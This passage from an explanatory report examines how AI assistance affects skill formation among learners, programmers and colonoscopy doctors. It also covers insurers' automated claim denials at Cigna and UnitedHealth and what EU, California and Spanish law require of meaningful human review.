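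In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. This does not prove that asking for hints protects learning, because the people who asked for hints may already have been more able or more motivated. That was evidently true of the 37 people who had access to the AI but reported not using it. They solved 89%, well above the 77% in the group without access, although both groups had worked unaided.

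### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a skill that people learn at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

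Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The effect size, 0.738, is fairly large. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which was probably good practice.

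The group with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

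| How they used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
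| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or only about concepts averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, curious programmers may have learned more whatever they did. Still, those who asked only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI write everything, so learning need not take much longer.

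Since GPT-4o, many coding tools have begun to carry out a whole task from one instruction. Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further, because users no longer have to think through what to ask. They quizzed participants straight after the tasks, so the results don't show how much either group would have known a month later.

### Losing a skill, never acquiring it, or trying less hard

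All three can lower someone's performance on a day without AI. The programmers didn't know Trio beforehand, so their low scores show that they never fully learned it. Bainbridge saw the same danger for later generations of plant operators. The people solving fractions had presumably learned them at school, and a quarter of an hour with a chatbot is unlikely to have made them forget. They missed practice that the others got, and some seem to have given up sooner.

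The Polish doctors had plenty of skill to lose, but they seem unlikely to have lost it through lack of use. Osmani doubted that this could happen in three months to people with almost three decades of experience. The doctors also kept practising without the AI, which was off in 47% of the later examinations.

If AI did cause the fall, it more likely did so by making the doctors search less carefully. In a letter about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching systematically. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. A doctor could keep this habit on days without AI and lose it soon after the AI is removed for good, which would fit the Norwegian results.

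Data on how long the doctors spent looking would have helped to test this, but the Polish researchers did not have it. They could also show the same doctors recorded examinations and pay them for each adenoma they spot. If the doctors did as well as before, their skill would be intact and the problem would be effort or habit.

In a different letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that some loss of practice may be acceptable. A doctor who relies on AI to spot polyps can concentrate on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

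### Why support workers kept some of their gains

These findings seem to conflict with those on the software company's support workers, who remained more productive during the assistant's outages than they had been before it arrived. The conflict arises partly because one study compared the support workers with their own past performance, while the other compared the programmers with people who had learned without AI. The programmers who used AI also learned, but less than those who didn't. Nobody tested whether the support workers would have learned more without the assistant.

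The work differed too. Support workers saw good replies to the same kinds of problem over several months, and could see from customers' reactions which ones worked. They could reuse a phrase or a solution the next day. Someone who copies the answer to a fraction problem sees only a number, which doesn't help with the next problem.

Support workers were also supposed to read a suggestion before sending it, and they could not skip a customer during an outage the way participants skipped a fraction problem. Finally, the company measured how many problems workers resolved per hour, and a worker can become faster at common problems without understanding them well enough to handle a new one. The Trio quiz came closer to testing that understanding.

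Staff who perform better with AI do not always keep that improvement when they work without it, even if they lose none of their existing skills. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies, one of workplace writing and one of consultants doing data science, in which the improvement disappeared when people had to work without AI.

### Countermeasures

Liu and colleagues describe an experiment by Bastani and others in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and later did worse without it. A version designed as a tutor, which guided students through the work without giving away the answer, partly reduced the harm. This fits the better results of people who asked for hints or explanations, but staff with a queue of customers may have less patience for a tutor than students do. Anthropic points out that some AI products already have learning modes, but its experiment did not test them.

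Most other remedies are only proposals. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to work regularly without AI and take formal tests of competence. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend similar practice for working doctors, and software that shows how uncertain it is. The Polish researchers mention "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice. The trials that had doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice measured their accuracy with AI, so they do not show whether this preserves their skill when they work without AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American there was no established solution yet.

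Practice without AI is the most popular idea for keeping skills, but doctors at the Polish centres already worked without it almost half the time. If AI caused the fall there, that much practice did not prevent it. Sessions in which doctors get feedback on what they missed might help more than ordinary days with the software switched off.

Van de Sande and colleagues also propose that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. This would at least reveal a problem, but a hospital would need about 800 examinations done without AI from before AI was introduced, and another 800 from afterwards, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 19 Polish doctors together performed fewer than that in each period, so an audit could be practical for a large department but would take years to detect a decline in one doctor.

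## Insurance claims and the law: when human review is only a formality

A reviewer's skill makes no difference if she doesn't look at the case. According to internal documents that ProPublica examined with The Capitol Forum and reported on in March 2023, doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. Cigna's doctors signed the rejections, but if the reporting is right, their review was nominal.

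### How Cigna's doctors rejected claims in batches

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. The company made a list of tests and treatments and the illnesses for which it would cover each one. Software checks whether the procedure and diagnosis on a claim match the list. If they do, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for the insurer, to sign the rejection. Like Robodebt, PxDx appears to apply fixed rules.

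Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these rejections in batches without opening patients' files. One said that 50 took about ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had bone pain, and his physician suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A $350 blood test confirmed it, but Cigna refused to pay for the test, calling it "not medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor apparently consulted his records and upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test.

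Reading every file would have defeated the purpose of PxDx. Former executives said an ordinary rejection, which involves a nurse and a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it expected to reject about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim. Cigna added the test. Reviewing those claims individually, at even $200 each, would have cost about $3.6 million a year, more than the expected savings.

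Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody is denied care because the reviews take place after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit brought by members of its health plans, Cigna says that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

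Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor may need only the codes to see that a claim isn't covered. But a doctor who sees only the codes can't tell a claim with an incomplete diagnosis code from a claim for an unnecessary test.

Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors used the system, but a federal judge also rejected this part of its defence. He held that the plan's plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Courts assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so he did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also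 dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs.

The case is still undecided. Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that Cigna members asked a California federal court on 30 October, apparently in this case, to let them sue on behalf of 3 million people. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) by the two sides.

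### nH Predict and the length of nursing home stays

UnitedHealth, another American insurer, faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need nursing home care after an illness or injury. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, which compares each patient with about six million others in a database. Insurers have used it in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to America's public health insurance for older people.

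The two sides disagree about whether the estimate determines when the insurer stops paying. In *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, Becker's quotes a spokesperson for Optum, a UnitedHealth company, as saying that the tool is only "a guide" for planning care and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan.

However, reporters at the health news site STAT say in their summary for the Online Journalism Awards, *Denied by AI*, that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm predicted, and that employees who did not follow the predictions risked dismissal. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) adds that the target had earlier been 3%. The company's doctors deferred to the algorithm even when employees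 argued that a patient needed more time.

STAT's Ross and Herman describe a patient, Ms Walter, for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 16.6 days. A margin of 1% on that stay is only about four hours. A naviHealth medical director cited the prediction two days before Ms Walter's insurer, a different company that had hired naviHealth, stopped paying. Because the target applied overall, a case manager could presumably let one patient stay longer if another left early, but that would have given her a reason to send the second patient home.

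The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors and threatened to fire staff who departed from its predictions.

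In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of their seven claims, mostly because federal Medicare law overrides state law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let the two contract claims proceed because the court could settle them by reading the insurance documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions. The ruling also notes that UnitedHealth "denies any use" of nH Predict. The company presumably meant use in coverage decisions, because it later told the court that it had not used the tool before July 2019.

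No court has yet decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later but required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the tool works, whether the company designed it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company rewarded or disciplined staff. UnitedHealth did not have to disclose the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. Other changes at the company could have contributed to the increase.

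On 1 September 2026, the judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The latest filing Georgetown Law lists is another scheduling order, from 18 September.

### The "90% error rate"

The lawsuit over nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed won more than 90% of the time, which social media posts often misreport as the tool being wrong 90% of the time. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an October 2026 newsletter critical of insurers, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980, so the true error rate could be almost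 anything.

The newsletter also cites a finding by federal investigators that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 97% of appealed nursing home denials that naviHealth had processed. But the reversal rate for all appealed nursing home denials was about 95%, so the naviHealth figure is weak evidence against nH Predict in particular.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to examine a case, and the patient's records as well as the billing codes. She also needs to know the relevant field, since a doctor who has only treated children may not know how soon a 91-year-old with a broken leg can manage at home. She must have the authority to change the decision, and her employer must not punish her for using it.

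If any one of these is missing, the others can be useless. Cigna's medical directors had the authority to refuse a denial, but former colleagues said they didn't have the time or the patient's file. At naviHealth, if STAT's reporting is right, case managers knew their patients but risked their jobs by disagreeing with the algorithm.

Time is the easiest of these to check from outside, because a daily quota fixes it:

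seconds per case = 3,600 × hours worked / number of cases

For a doctor who does nothing else for eight hours, this gives:

| Cases per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 96 | 5 minutes |
| 480 | 1 minute |
| 3,025 | 9.5 seconds |
| 24,000 | 1.2 seconds |

The third row uses the workload of one Cigna doctor who, according to the company's scorecard, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, or 3,025 on each of about 40 working days. If she spent a full eight-hour day on them, she had at most 9.5 seconds per claim. This limit doesn't depend on the disputed 1.2-second average. To give each claim five minutes, Cigna would have needed about 32 doctors working full time.

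A quota can also discourage disagreement without any formal penalty. Suppose a reviewer has an average of five minutes per case, and overturning a decision takes an extra 15 minutes because she has to write down her reasons. If she overturns one case in ten, writing up reasons takes an average of 1.5 minutes per case and leaves 3.5 minutes for reading. If one decision in three is wrong, she can't correct them all and meet the quota, because the writing alone would take the full five minutes per case and leave no time for reading.

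### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Overseers must therefore be able to examine a case meaningfully, not just be present. But the rules generally don't require them to examine each case, and set no minimum time for a review.

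The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but changes to the Act that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act might not cover tools like Cigna's or UnitedHealth's. Its list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but not claims handling by private insurers. PxDx might not count as AI, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

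Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, people can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

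Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could seemingly avoid it by having an employee sign off on each decision. European regulators have tried to prevent this. Under their guidance, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must examine the decision meaningfully and have the authority and competence to change it.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores for how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have little protection, because the lender may not know how SCHUFA arrived at the score.

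Under SCHUFA, whether a score counts as the decision depends on how much it influences the outcome, so having a person at the end of the process is not a sufficient defence. If a European insurer's doctors almost always followed a predicted length of stay, a court could treat the prediction as the decision. But the judgment does not define how strong the influence has to be, and a patient would need the insurer's records to prove how strong it was.

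### California's medical rule and Spain's right to a person

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, most clearly requires a meaningful examination. It prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or other competent health professional may do so, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so Cigna would gain little by denying that PxDx is an algorithm. But it sets no minimum review time, so insurers could still set quotas. The law would probably not apply to nH Predict, because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage.

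Laws that give customers a right to speak to a person usually require less. Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service prohibits large companies and providers of basic services such as energy from relying only on automated systems. Customers can ask for a human, and companies have until late December 2026 to adapt. Since June 2026, a separate EU rule has let people who buy financial services online ask to speak to a person if the seller uses a chatbot or similar tool to explain the product.

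Both rules mainly guarantee that a person is present. The customer with the leaking kettle could insist on speaking to an employee, but the employee might only be able to repeat the refusal. The right is still useful when the chatbot has misunderstood the question or when the employee can grant a refund.

### Do oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, because they often fail to recognise when an algorithm is wrong. Having a person involved still reassures the public, so governments can adopt flawed systems that they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the officials who chose the system.

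Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Cigna is a private company, but PxDx fits his argument well. A former official who helped conceive the system told ProPublica that he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers approved it. The doctors' signatures presumably made the system easier to defend. Cigna used it for more than ten years before the public learned how it worked.

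The best reply to Green is that people can enforce a promise of human review. In both lawsuits, important legal claims survived because the insurers' documents said medical staff would make the decisions. The patients would have had a much weaker case if those documents had said software would decide. Maryland's insurance regulator also told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law.

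But the patients could enforce the promise only after journalists had obtained internal documents. An oversight rule is therefore much more useful if companies also have to record how long reviewers spend, what they see and how often they disagree with the algorithm, and let a regulator inspect the records. This would answer part of Green's objection, although it would not show whether an agency should be using the algorithm at all.

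### Does required review change outcomes?

There is little direct evidence on the effects of these laws. In an experiment published in 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. This supports Green's view that adding a person is not enough, though the decisions were simulated and the participants had no legal duty to examine each case.

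A second review on appeal can change many outcomes. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the time, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in ten. The first reviewer wasn't necessarily careless in each of these cases, because doctors often send additional records with an appeal. Patients who appeal may also have stronger cases than those who don't.

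Most people never get this second review. According to ProPublica, the chair of a congressional committee noted in 2023 that members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five denials of prior authorisation and won about 80% of those appeals. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal PxDx denials. If that was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 rejections went unchallenged.

A regulator could estimate what share of Cigna's 300,000 rejections were wrong by having independent doctors reread a random sample of the files. With 400 files, the estimate would be accurate to within about five percentage points. At 15 minutes per file, this would take 100 hours, as long as Cigna's doctors would have spent on all 300,000 rejections at 1.2 seconds each.
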